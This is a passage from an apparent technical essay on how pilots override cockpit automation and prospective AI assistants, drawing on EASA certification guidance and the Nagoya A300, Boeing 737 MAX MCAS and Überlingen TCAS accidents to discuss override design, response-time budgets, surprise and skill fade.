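EASA's requirements for conventional automation are far more specific. CS 25.1329 covers flight guidance systems, which include the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust control. CS 25.1329 and its American counterpart, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, both require quick-disengagement controls for each pilot. The EASA text and its guidance appear in *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*.

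The autopilot's disconnect button must be on each pilot's control wheel or its equivalent. Under the guidance, a pilot should be able to find it without looking and press it without shifting grip, while the other hand stays on the thrust levers. Pressing it should not move the wheel. The applicant must assess what would happen if the button failed to disconnect the autopilot. If the assessment shows that pilots need another way to disconnect it, EASA accepts a bar on the autopilot's control panel or the trim switch on the wheel, among other means, but not a circuit breaker.

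When the autopilot disconnects, both pilots must get a visual and an aural warning that they cannot confuse with any other in the cockpit. The sound should last for at least one full cycle even if a pilot disconnected the autopilot on purpose, because the other pilot may not have seen it happen. For automatic thrust, the rule requires only a caution, which is a less urgent alert.

A pilot can also push or pull the controls against the autopilot. EASA's guidance to CS 25.1329 uses "override" only for this kind of action, which prevents, opposes or alters an operation without first disengaging the function. The general sense of the word also includes pressing the button to disengage it. A pilot may have a good reason to act on the controls first, for example when a collision-avoidance system calls for an immediate climb.

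The autopilot should disengage when the pilot applies significant force to the controls, but not when someone bumps the column while getting into a seat. A threshold of 111 newtons, roughly the weight of 11 kilograms, has proved suitable on some aircraft outside the approach. Higher thresholds have been acceptable on some types during approach, landing and go-around, to avoid unwanted disconnections.

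A steady push below the threshold is more of a problem, because the autopilot stays on and may compensate for it. EASA says this should not lead to a hazard, such as automatic trim running so far that the aircraft pitches sharply when the autopilot disconnects. If no amount of force disconnects the autopilot, the applicant has to show that its response to the force is safe.

The pilot must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force, but automatic thrust may stay engaged while the pilot does so. A firm push on the control column, by contrast, normally disengages the autopilot. Pilots therefore need to know whether overriding a system by hand will disengage it or may only interrupt it.

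### Rejecting an action, suspending a function or switching off the system

Overrides also differ in how much of the automation they stop. A pilot who dislikes a new target speed can enter another and leave the automation running. Disconnecting the automatic thrust stops all its speed commands, but the autopilot keeps steering. To take over completely, the pilot has to disconnect both, using one button on the wheel and another on the thrust levers.

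A narrow override preserves the help the pilot still wants, but the pilot must know which part of the system is causing the trouble and which control affects it. Switching everything off requires much less diagnosis, but it gives the pilot more work when something has already gone wrong.

Switching off a system can also remove functions the pilot had forgotten it performed. In its guidance on abnormal situations, EASA notes that deactivating an AI-based system has consequences the user may not be aware of, and that the system should point them out. For example, an assistant that extends the flaps might also check that the aircraft stays below the maximum speed for each flap setting, so turning it off to stop one flap movement would end that check too.

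These points suggest that a cockpit should offer narrow overrides for routine disagreements and one simple way to switch off the whole system when the pilot doesn't understand what is happening. In 1994, the crew of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya tried to cancel one autopilot mode while pushing against it, but left the autopilot engaged for half a minute.

### The Nagoya accident

China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R with 271 people on board, was approaching Nagoya from Taipei on the evening of 26 April 1994. The first officer was flying by hand while the captain monitored. The following account is from the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

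At 20:14:05 local time, at about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever. This lever sits beneath the thrust lever's knob, and the fingers pull it in the same direction as they pull to reduce thrust. Engine thrust rose, and the flight director changed to go-around mode, which commands a climb. The captain noticed within seconds and told the first officer to disengage it. The aircraft levelled off above the path to the runway.

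Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The investigators could not determine which pilot did it or why, but thought the crew may have wanted help returning to the approach path. Because the flight director was still in go-around mode, the autopilots also started in that mode. The first officer was pushing the control wheel forward to descend.

The rest of the accident depended on how the tail works. An A300's horizontal stabiliser is a large surface whose angle can change. The control wheel moves the elevators, which are smaller surfaces on the stabiliser's rear edge. The stabiliser provides trim, so the pilot or autopilot doesn't normally have to hold the elevators at an angle. The stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so each degree of stabiliser movement has a much larger effect than a degree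 of elevator movement.

The first officer pushed hard enough to override the autopilot's control of the elevators, as the designers had intended. But the autopilot still controlled the stabiliser, and moved it from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit, in about 18 seconds to produce the climb that the elevators were preventing. For a while the elevators and stabiliser roughly cancelled each other out, and the aircraft began to descend, which may have made the push look successful.

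The first officer apparently also used the trim switch three times to reduce the force on the wheel. The switch had no effect because the design disabled it while an autopilot was engaged. The captain twice more pointed out that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The crew seem to have tried to leave that mode by pressing the button for landing mode, but that button alone could not cancel it. They first had to select other modes for both vertical and lateral control.

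The first officer disconnected both autopilots 44 seconds after triggering the lever. The stabiliser stayed where it was. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," the first officer reported. Eight seconds after the disconnection, automatic stall protection increased thrust, which on this aircraft pitched the nose up further.

The captain took over at 20:15:03 and pushed the wheel fully forward, but the aircraft kept climbing. Eight seconds later he gave up the landing and applied go-around thrust. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, the speed dropped sharply and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever, and 264 people died.

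### Why the crew kept pushing

Disconnecting the autopilots early would have stopped the stabiliser moving. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission gave possible reasons why the captain kept telling the first officer to push instead. He may not have realised the autopilots were on, or may have thought the first officer had cancelled go-around mode. He may also have believed, from his experience of the Boeing 747, that a pilot could overpower the autopilot.

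Two gauges and two striped wheels on the central pedestal showed the trim moving, but they were not always in the pilots' view, and the cockpit was dark. An audible warning for stabiliser movement sounded only in manual flight. Airbus had planned to use it in automatic flight as well, but when the British authority asked for less of the sound during automatic landings, Airbus disabled it whenever an autopilot was in command.

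The manual was also confusing because it presented overpowering the autopilot as a protection against autopilot faults, but warned pilots not to do it when the autopilot was working normally. A pilot who feels unexpected resistance cannot easily tell which case applies.

Airbus already knew of the hazard. Crews had worked against the autopilot in similar incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993 Airbus recommended a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, above 400 feet, when a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the wheel. China Airlines planned to fit it when the flight control computers next needed repair, but none had gone for repair before the accident. The commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft out of this condition.

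The commission also criticised the crew for not understanding the automatic flight system well enough and the captain for taking over late, so better override logic would not have fixed every problem. But training is a weak defence against a design in which a natural response makes the situation worse. The first officer was pushing in the direction he wanted the aircraft to go, and the harder and longer he pushed, the worse his situation became.

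### Four conditions for a usable override

The Nagoya accident suggests that a pilot can rely on an override if the system yields to the pilot, the crew can tell that it has yielded, it does not resume without being asked, and the crew can control the aircraft afterwards.

At Nagoya the first officer overrode the autopilot's control of the elevators, which he could feel, but lost control of the stabiliser without being able to feel it. A system that uses several controls towards one goal must therefore abandon that goal when a pilot opposes it, or at least stop pursuing it through other controls. EASA now says that automatic trim should not run against the pilot's commands in a way that produces unacceptable motion. Yet it still allows designers to disable the pilot's trim switch while the autopilot is engaged, so another pilot could press the switch and get no response.

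Manufacturers also differ in how they make an autopilot yield to the pilot. The *G LGNO Safety Recommendation Document* records a December 2016 reply in which the FAA said it knew of only one large transport type, the Saab 2000, that had none of three safeguards. The autopilot may disconnect under force, it may disconnect when the pilot uses the main trim switch, or a cut-out may detect opposing inputs and either stop the trim or disconnect the autopilot. Other types the FAA knew of had at least one of these, but not necessarily the same one. A pilot who changes aircraft may therefore find that the same push has a different result, and the captain's 747 experience could have misled him in this way.

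The disconnect warning meets the second condition when the whole autopilot disconnects, but partial overrides are harder to indicate. On the A300-600, selecting a new vertical mode removed the words "GO AROUND" from the display even though part of the go-around function remained active. A crew checking the display would have concluded that they had cancelled the mode.

The Nagoya accident supports the third condition less directly, because the first officer never stopped pushing on the wheel for long. But the design carried the risk, because the autopilot's actuators reconnected to the elevators when a pilot released the wheel, without a new command from the crew. The risk is greater with automation that repeats its action, as MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX did after pilots countered it with the trim switches.

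The last condition can conflict with the first. An autopilot that is holding an aircraft far out of trim may cause a violent pitch change if it disconnects as soon as a pilot touches the controls. In its guidance, EASA therefore prefers the autopilot to stay engaged in that case while an alert warns the crew, an approach it calls "Bark before Bite". The pilots can then take hold of the controls before disconnecting the autopilot. In normal conditions, disconnection may cause no more than a minor disturbance that pilots can easily handle.

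### A system that configures the aircraft for landing

The assistant in EASA's Level 2A example, which configures the aircraft for approach, can fail in much the same way as the A300's autopilot. CS 25.1329 would probably not cover most of what the assistant does, because flaps and landing gear are not part of a flight guidance system. CS 25.1302's general rule that crews must be able to intervene would still apply, but it does not require anything as specific as a button on the control wheel.

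Suppose the pilot tells the assistant to prepare for landing. It lowers the gear, extends the flaps in steps and reduces the target speed to suit each step. If it briefly announced each step beforehand and left time for a veto, the pilot would have some control over the timing without having to consent to each one separately.

Air traffic control then asks the crew to keep the speed up, and the pilot moves the flap lever back to stop the next extension. If the assistant stops extending the flaps but keeps its speed target, it will continue slowing the aircraft towards a speed that is safe only with more flap. Moving the lever should therefore also cancel the speed reduction tied to that extension, and the display should show which tasks the assistant has stopped and which it is still doing.

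The assistant must then leave the flaps alone until the crew gives a new instruction. A simple program that extends them whenever the speed falls below a set value would repeat the rejected action as soon as the aircraft slowed again. A busy crew may forget that it now has to set the flaps itself, but a reminder at a suitable height would be better than automatic resumption, since the pilot may have had a good reason to refuse.

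Keeping the aircraft controllable after a veto is more complicated with flaps than with a radio. Extended flaps let the wing produce enough lift at low speed, so retracting them immediately after a veto could bring the aircraft close to a stall. The assistant might safely reverse the movement at high speed, but at low speed it should hold the current setting and let the pilot decide. In a related case, cockpit sounds on the Nagoya recordings suggest that the first officer may have raised the flap lever by more than the one step that was normal after starting a go-around.

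The go-around also needs a wider override than the flap lever provides, because a pilot who abandons the landing no longer wants the aircraft configured for it, including any steps still to come. Selecting a go-around should immediately cancel the assistant's landing task, with no separate menu or button, so that the assistant cannot extend more flap while the autopilot is flying the climb.

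## The time and skill needed to take over

A pilot who has stopped a wrong action still has to do the task the system was doing. Vetoing a flap extension takes about a second, but the pilot then has to keep the aircraft at a speed that suits the current flap setting. An override therefore protects the aircraft only if the pilot has enough time to take over and can still do the task.

### The time budget

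The time available runs from the moment the system goes wrong until the pilot can no longer prevent the harm. Five things have to fit into it:

detection + diagnosis + decision + control input + aircraft response < time before harm

A disconnect button on the control wheel shortens only the control input, which is usually the quickest part of taking over. Pilots often don't immediately notice a wrong action by the system, and then they need time to work out what it means. These steps can overlap. A pilot who feels the nose drop will normally pull back before knowing why, and if that works, there is more time to diagnose the problem.

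At Level 1B, the time available to correct an error usually starts when the pilot acts on a bad recommendation, but at Level 2A it starts when the system itself acts, which may happen while the pilot is looking elsewhere.

### How MCAS worked

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019 show how pilots can run out of time to take over. The system involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional software rather than machine learning, so it would have no EASA AI level. But the pilots had to notice an automatic action, stop it and fly on, as they would with a Level 2 system.

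The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added MCAS to counter this. According to the 2019 final report on Lion Air flight 610 by the KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots needed no simulator training to switch to it.

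*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the American accident investigation agency, the NTSB, describes MCAS as Boeing first delivered it. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. If the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, then moved it back once the angle had fallen. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the angle still read high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

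The restart made sense if the angle really was high, because the nose would still need lowering. On each accident flight, however, a single faulty sensor read higher than the one on the opposite side, by about 20 degrees on one flight and about 59 on the other. The reading stayed high after each correction, so MCAS kept restarting.

The crews had several ways to oppose it, but each left them with something else to do.

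| Override | Effect on MCAS | What the pilot still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Trim switches on the control wheel | Stopped or reversed the movement, but MCAS could restart after five seconds | Undo each new movement completely |
| Cutout switches on the centre stand | Disconnected all electric trim, including MCAS | Trim with a hand-turned wheel |
| Control column | Raised the nose with the elevators but left MCAS running | Keep pulling, harder each time |
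| Flap lever | Kept MCAS inactive while the flaps were out | Stay below the flap speed limit |

Small shortfalls in trimming add up, even if the pilot responds to every activation. At low speed, one activation could move the stabiliser by as much as 2.5 degrees. If the pilot reversed only 2 degrees each time, five activations would leave the stabiliser 2.5 degrees further nose-down than at the start.

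### Three flights

The first crew to encounter the fault, on Lion Air flight 043, recovered. The flight left Denpasar for Jakarta on the evening of 28 October 2018 with a newly fitted angle-of-attack sensor misaligned by about 21 degrees. The stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started on the captain's side just after take-off and continued for about 96 minutes until landing. The captain compared the displays, decided that his own were wrong and handed control to the first officer.

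While the captain was reaching for a checklist, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told him that the aircraft was descending. The first officer found the control column heavy. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain recognised a runaway stabiliser and used the cutout switches. A few minutes later he switched the trim back on, but the nose-down movements returned almost immediately, so he cut it out again for the rest of the flight.

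According to the KNKT, the first officer had already complained that the column was heavy when the captain made an urgency call at 14:25:46. The crew used the cutout switches at 14:28:08. Even this successful takeover therefore took more than two minutes, with an extra person in the cockpit. The captain later described feeling panic and mental pressure. In his written report, he mentioned disagreeing instruments and trim running the wrong way, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches.

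The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as flight 610. The left stick shaker started again at take-off, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. When the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed back. About five seconds later, the stabiliser moved again.

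The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS, but retracted them again. Over the next six minutes, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully undo. All 189 people on board died.

After that accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the symptoms and telling pilots to set the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches on 10 March 2019, but the aircraft still crashed.

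On that flight, the left sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. According to the NTSB, the first nose-down movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim back about three seconds after it ended, but only partly countered it. He fully countered the next movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew discussed the cutout switches and moved them. This stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric trim that could have raised the nose quickly.

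The pilots had to keep pulling to hold the aircraft level. They reported that the hand wheel did not work; at high speed, air loads on the stabiliser can make the wheel very hard to turn. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric nose-up inputs, which suggests the crew had switched the trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died.

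Investigators still disagree about parts of this accident. The Ethiopian final report, summarised in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS. The NTSB later called the report's finding about missing documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent operators information on MCAS four months before the accident. The French investigation agency, BEA (2023), accepted the conclusions about MCAS but wanted more analysis of what the crew did between the sensor's failure and the first MCAS activation.

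The BEA's point affects the time a crew has to take over. A crew dealing with a stick shaker and disagreeing instruments has less attention left for the stabiliser when it starts to move, and any speed the aircraft gains in the meantime makes the hand wheel harder to turn. The disagreement doesn't weaken the evidence that knowing the procedure wasn't enough. The crew had to trim the aircraft before cutting out the electric trim, and they had to work that out during a continuous stall warning.

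### The response that Boeing assumed

Before certification, Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two steps below catastrophic. For this rating, it assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser movement from the trim wheel, the flight path or the force on the column, and would treat continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. The agency's flight test guide stated that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve unusual control forces.

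Because the rating was only "major", Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous failure analysis that a higher rating requires. The assumption about the pilots thus helped justify less scrutiny of the system they would have to override.

Boeing also tested the assumption in a simulator, but under conditions that made the pilots' job easier:

- The test moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading, so there was no stick shaker and no disagreement between instruments.
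- The KNKT found that Boeing simulated a movement of 0.6 degrees, the limit at high speed, and not the 2.5 degrees possible at low speed.
- Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but did not simulate them. They judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to trim out each movement.

The assumed response time is commonly reported as three seconds. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) describes it as the time in which Boeing expected a crew to deal with a malfunction correctly. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* traces the figure to FAA guidance. In the FAA's older guidance on testing autopilot failures, the test pilot waited three seconds after recognising a failure in cruise before acting, and one second on approach. These delays exclude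 the time a pilot needs to notice the failure.

Both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. The NTSB reports that the stabiliser moved for ten seconds on both flights before the crews trimmed back, so the eight seconds may refer to an earlier reaction, such as pulling on the column. Based on the timings for the Ethiopian flight, the captain first trimmed about 12 seconds after the stabiliser began to move.

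Even a pilot who knew about MCAS in advance could respond slowly. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a 2012 simulator session and found the result catastrophic.

This handful of flights shows that assuming a three-second response was a poor basis for this design, which had to tolerate slow crews as well as quick ones, but it can't establish a typical response time. The pilots were flying by hand when MCAS activated, so they were already holding the controls, whereas a pilot watching a Level 2 system may first have to take hold of them.

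NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what these crews experienced. In September 2019 the agency made seven recommendations to the FAA. The NTSB wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to reassess designs that depend on an immediate and correct response from pilots, considering every alert that might accompany the failure. It also wanted the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and to require their use. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already pointed out in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design.

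### Sixteen seconds from 200 feet

Suppose a Level 2A system is landing an airliner at 140 knots on the usual three-degree path. At 200 feet, a common decision height, it decides to continue although a vehicle is on the runway. The aircraft is moving along its path at about 236 feet per second, so it descends at about 12.4 feet per second and covers the remaining 200 feet in about 16 seconds.

Those 16 seconds must cover both the pilot's response and the time the aircraft needs to stop descending. If the pilot raises the nose enough to accelerate the aircraft upwards at a tenth of gravity, or 3.2 feet per second squared, the aircraft stops descending after 3.9 seconds and loses another 24 feet in that time. This assumes that the acceleration begins immediately and that the aircraft has enough speed.

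A fault might also make the aircraft descend faster. At twice the normal rate, the aircraft loses the 200 feet in eight seconds. Stopping the descent takes about 96 feet, four times as much height as at the normal rate, because this height grows with the square of the descent rate. The last column of the table shows this case.

| Time before the pilot moves the controls | Height lost by then, normal descent | Height left when the descent stops | Height left if the fault doubles the descent rate |
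|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second (older test delay on approach) | 12 feet | 164 feet | 80 feet |
| 3 seconds (assumed for MCAS) | 37 feet | 139 feet | 30 feet |
| 8 seconds (reported for Lion Air) | 99 feet | 77 feet | None; the aircraft hits the ground |
| 12 seconds (Ethiopian Airlines, first trim input) | 149 feet | 27 feet | None; the aircraft hits the ground |

On the normal descent path, even the slowest of these responses leaves a small margin. If the fault steepens the descent, a three-second response is barely fast enough and an eight-second one is too late. Whether a pilot can oversee a landing system therefore depends partly on how violently the system can fail. Designers can restrict this by limiting how fast the system may pitch the nose down, which could help more than a better warning.

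The response times in the last two rows come from climbing aircraft with several alerts sounding, so they do not predict how quickly pilots would respond during a landing. Crews on final approach expect that they may have to go around and have practised it many times. A go-around also removes most of the time needed for diagnosis, because it is the right response to a blocked runway, a lost signal or a doubtful decision by the system. The pilot can start climbing before knowing which of these has occurred, provided that selecting the go-around also cancels the system's landing task. The MCAS crews had no equally familiar action that suited every cause they might have suspected.

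### What the system should do when it fails

Issue 02 has four objectives for managing failures of an AI-based system. Under HF-31, the system should diagnose the failure and show the pilot the relevant information. Under HF-32, it should propose a solution, and under HF-33, it should help carry that solution out. HF-34 only requires the system to inform the pilot that it keeps failure logs for later analysis.

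EASA's anticipated means of compliance suit failures that leave the user a good deal of time. The system should tell the user what went wrong, why, how it affects the output, when normal operation is expected to resume, and where to get support. It should also offer alternatives, such as a backup or a manual process. None of the four objectives sets a time limit. Such detailed information could help a crew whose route-planning assistant fails in cruise, but at 200 feet the pilot has time for only one short instruction, perhaps "Landing system failed, go around".

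They also rely on the system to detect its own failure, which neither MCAS nor a model that gives a wrong output with high confidence could do. Under HF-33, the system proposes a remedy and carries it out once the pilot confirms, so the pilot has to judge a proposal from equipment that has just failed.

EASA's guidance on safety risk mitigation (SRM-02) offers a better arrangement for urgent failures. A monitor watches the learned component's output, disables the component if necessary, and switches the function to a traditional backup system. EASA notes that the applicant may have to make this protection independent of the learned component. A conventional autopilot that held a steady climb after such a failure would give the pilot minutes instead of seconds to take over.

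EASA intends this extra layer for risks that remain when an applicant can't fully meet the objectives on explanation and on training the model, and considers it more likely to be needed at higher AI levels. The layer is also worth using when a pilot can't realistically respond before harm occurs, because something else then has to respond first.

The NTSB also recommended design standards for diagnostic tools in ordinary aircraft, to direct crews to the most urgent action when several alerts appear together. It compared the MAX accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the crew received a succession of failure messages that did not help them identify blocked airspeed sensors as the cause. A Level 2 system that takes data from many sources could produce a similar series of messages when one source fails.

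### Startle and surprise

In a 2017 paper on unexpected events in the cockpit, Annemarie Landman and colleagues distinguished startle from surprise, which people often confuse. Startle is a fast bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expected and what they perceive, and lasts until they find an explanation that fits. A silent change of target speed might surprise a pilot without startling them.

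For oversight of AI, surprise is probably a greater problem than startle, because a startled pilot may lose a few seconds while a surprised one may keep using the old explanation to interpret new evidence. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had evidence of unreliable airspeed, a possible stall and a trim fault at the same time, and each pointed to a different checklist.

In another 2017 study, Landman's group had 20 airline pilots recover from expected and unexpected stalls in a simulator. The pilots had more difficulty following the standard recovery when the stall surprised them. Stephen Casner and colleagues found something similar in 2013 with 18 airline pilots, who responded quickly and alike to emergencies presented in the form familiar from training, but more slowly and with more variation to unexpected ones.

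Both studies involved trained pilots facing known emergencies with known remedies. Their results help explain why response times measured in tests can underestimate the time pilots need in service. A test pilot who knows that a failure is coming needs almost no time to detect it and can plan a response in advance.

### Which skills fade

Pilots who rarely do a task may also do it worse when they have to take over. In a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and hand control were a little rusty but had held up fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising an instrument failure.

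In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul airline fleets fly an instrument approach by hand from basic indications. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, followed the approach path less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school did.

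The two studies are compatible. Casner's group assessed whether pilots still had their basic skills, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured fine differences in precision across a much larger sample. A long-haul pilot may still fly an approach safely, but less precisely than a short-haul colleague. Neither experiment randomly assigned pilots to go without practice, so other differences between the fleets may explain part of the long-haul result.

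For AI at Levels 1B and 2, the loss of pilots' thinking skills deserves more attention than it usually gets. A system that ranks diversion airports doesn't reduce the pilot's practice at manual flying, but it takes over most of the comparison of fuel, weather and runway length. When it fails, the pilot must make that comparison with little recent experience. Casner's group suggested that such skills last better if pilots stay engaged while supervising the automation. Pilots can get some practice on every flight by working out the next step before the system shows it.

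### Practice when the system normally does the task

European licensing rules require airline pilots to have made three take-offs, approaches and landings in the previous 90 days. Such a count would be a poor measure of readiness to oversee an automatic landing system. A pilot could be good at landing by hand and still be slow to take over at 150 feet, when the aircraft is slightly out of trim and the system has not explained its last decision.

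Pilots need to practise both the task and taking over from the system. The obvious way to practise manual skills is to switch the system off on some ordinary flights. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, though it mainly had conventional autopilots in mind. Practising diversion decisions is even easier, since the crew can choose without the system's advice and then compare their choice with its recommendation.

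Pilots should practice sudden takeovers in a simulator, without knowing when they will come. In a 2018 experiment, Landman and colleagues trained two groups of ten airline pilots to deal with control problems, one with predictable scenarios and the other with varied, unpredictable ones. The second group did better when both faced a new, surprising problem. The sample was small, and because the test came soon after the training, the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

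If the system uses a learned model, instructors would need to vary its mistakes as well as their timing. If every simulator session contained the same false obstacle during taxi, crews would learn to reject only that obstacle. A useful programme would also include cases where the system is right and the pilot should leave it alone, because an unnecessary takeover at low height is also risky.

EASA's provisions support much of this but do not specify how much practice users need. Under ET-07, applicants should identify the new skills that users will need by comparing existing work with what the system requires. EASA expects theoretical and practical training followed by mentoring on the job. Under ET-08, applicants should assess the risk that users will lose skills and reduce it through training, such as practice in a controlled environment. Users should be tested at the end of the programme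 to show that their skills remain adequate.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's result suggests that the time since a pilot's last real practice matters. An applicant would therefore need to measure performance after a realistic gap in practice, because a test at the end of a course can't show whether a pilot will still have the skill eight months later. EASA specifies no maximum gap and no minimum number of manual flights.

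The duty is also split between organisations. ET-08 applies to the applicant, normally the manufacturer, but the airline decides how often its pilots fly by hand. An airline that wanted pilots to leave a fuel-saving system on whenever possible could undermine the assumptions behind the manufacturer's assessment without changing the equipment. Under provision ORG-08, organisations that operate AI-based systems should ensure that users' licences and certificates take account of those systems.

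EASA expects stricter measures against loss of skill at Level 2B than at 2A. At 2A, the division of tasks between pilot and AI is fixed, so an airline can tell which tasks its pilots no longer do. At 2B, the division changes in flight, so two pilots with the same hours on the same aircraft could have practised different tasks. The airline might need a record of which tasks each pilot has done by hand, and could use it to choose that pilot's next simulator exercises.

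## Systems that act before the pilot or limit what the pilot can override

In some emergencies the pilot has no time to take over, is unconscious, or is making a mistake. Systems built for these cases act without waiting for the pilot's consent, though most let the pilot stop the action. Some airliners also have limits that the pilot cannot exceed with the normal controls. All of these systems run conventional software.

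### Collision-avoidance advisories

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. It first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "Climb" or "Level off". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A pilot flying by hand can refuse the advisory by doing something else.

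On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The Tupolev's pilots followed the controller and the 757's pilots followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

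The Tupolev crew's decision to follow the controller instead of TCAS was understandable, because the controller had a radar picture and the rules did not clearly give TCAS priority. International rules now give it priority. But by overriding TCAS, the crew also removed the protection it gave the 757, whose pilots had followed their TCAS instructions.

Pilots still often fly advisories incorrectly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* gives these results from the 2021 edition of the study:

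| Crew's response | All advisories | "Climb" and "Descend" only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.7% | 33.7% |
| Changed the path but missed the target | 29.8% | 44.2% |
| Otherwise incorrect, including no response | 11.5% | 22.1% |

IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers, gives much worse figures from the same research, with 38% of responses correct and 34% in the opposite direction. The researchers measured compliance in two ways, and only one allowed for what the aircraft was doing when the advisory began, which probably explains the gap.

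Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS issues a "Climb" advisory. The more lenient method allows the pilot five seconds to react and then assumes a 0.25 g pull, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute each second. Eight seconds after the advisory, a pilot who responds this way has been pulling for three seconds, and the aircraft is still descending at about 50 feet per minute. This method counts that as compliance, while a method that ignores the starting vertical speed would count it as a failure.

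Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots failed to comply. In the United States, crews may decline an advisory if they believe following it would endanger the flight, or if they can see the other aircraft and stay clear of it. Some of the recorded failures may therefore have been deliberate and reasonable. Overall, though, Michalski and Drozdowski found that correct responses increased the vertical distance between the aircraft and incorrect ones reduced it.

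### Autopilots that fly the advisory

Airbus has connected TCAS to the autopilot. A traffic advisory arms the function, and a resolution advisory engages it. The autopilot then flies at a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the range that TCAS permits. Once the aircraft are clear of each other, the autopilot returns towards the selected altitude. The crew can disconnect the autopilot at any time and fly the advisory by hand. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of advisories.

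A 2011 modelling study by SESAR, the European air traffic management research programme, estimated the risk of collision if every aircraft with TCAS could respond to its advisories automatically. *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* gives this risk as a share of the risk without TCAS. The model assumed that 20% of pilots flying by hand ignored their advisories and that the rest made exactly the response that TCAS is designed for.

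| Response to advisories | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| By hand, with 20% of pilots not responding | 32.3% |
| By autopilot after four seconds, with the same pilots still not responding | 30.9% |
| By autopilot after four seconds, with every aircraft responding | 12.5% |

Almost all of the benefit came from more aircraft responding, and very little from more precise flying. If the autopilot waited seven seconds and the same pilots still opted out, the remaining risk rose to 38.6%, higher than with manual flying. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why a designer might want to make the automatic response hard to refuse.

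Pilots may still override an automatic response when the manoeuvre looks wrong. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that automatic responses increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climbs", in which the aircraft must climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Their abstract does not explain the result. One possible reason is that pilots disconnect the autopilot when they see it heading towards the other aircraft's altitude.

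Pilots still need to fly advisories by hand when the function fails or the aircraft lacks it. When Airbus published its article, just over 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft in service had the function active. The training programmes the article cites recommend practising the TCAS procedure at least once every three years, a long gap for a manoeuvre that pilots must begin within five seconds.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

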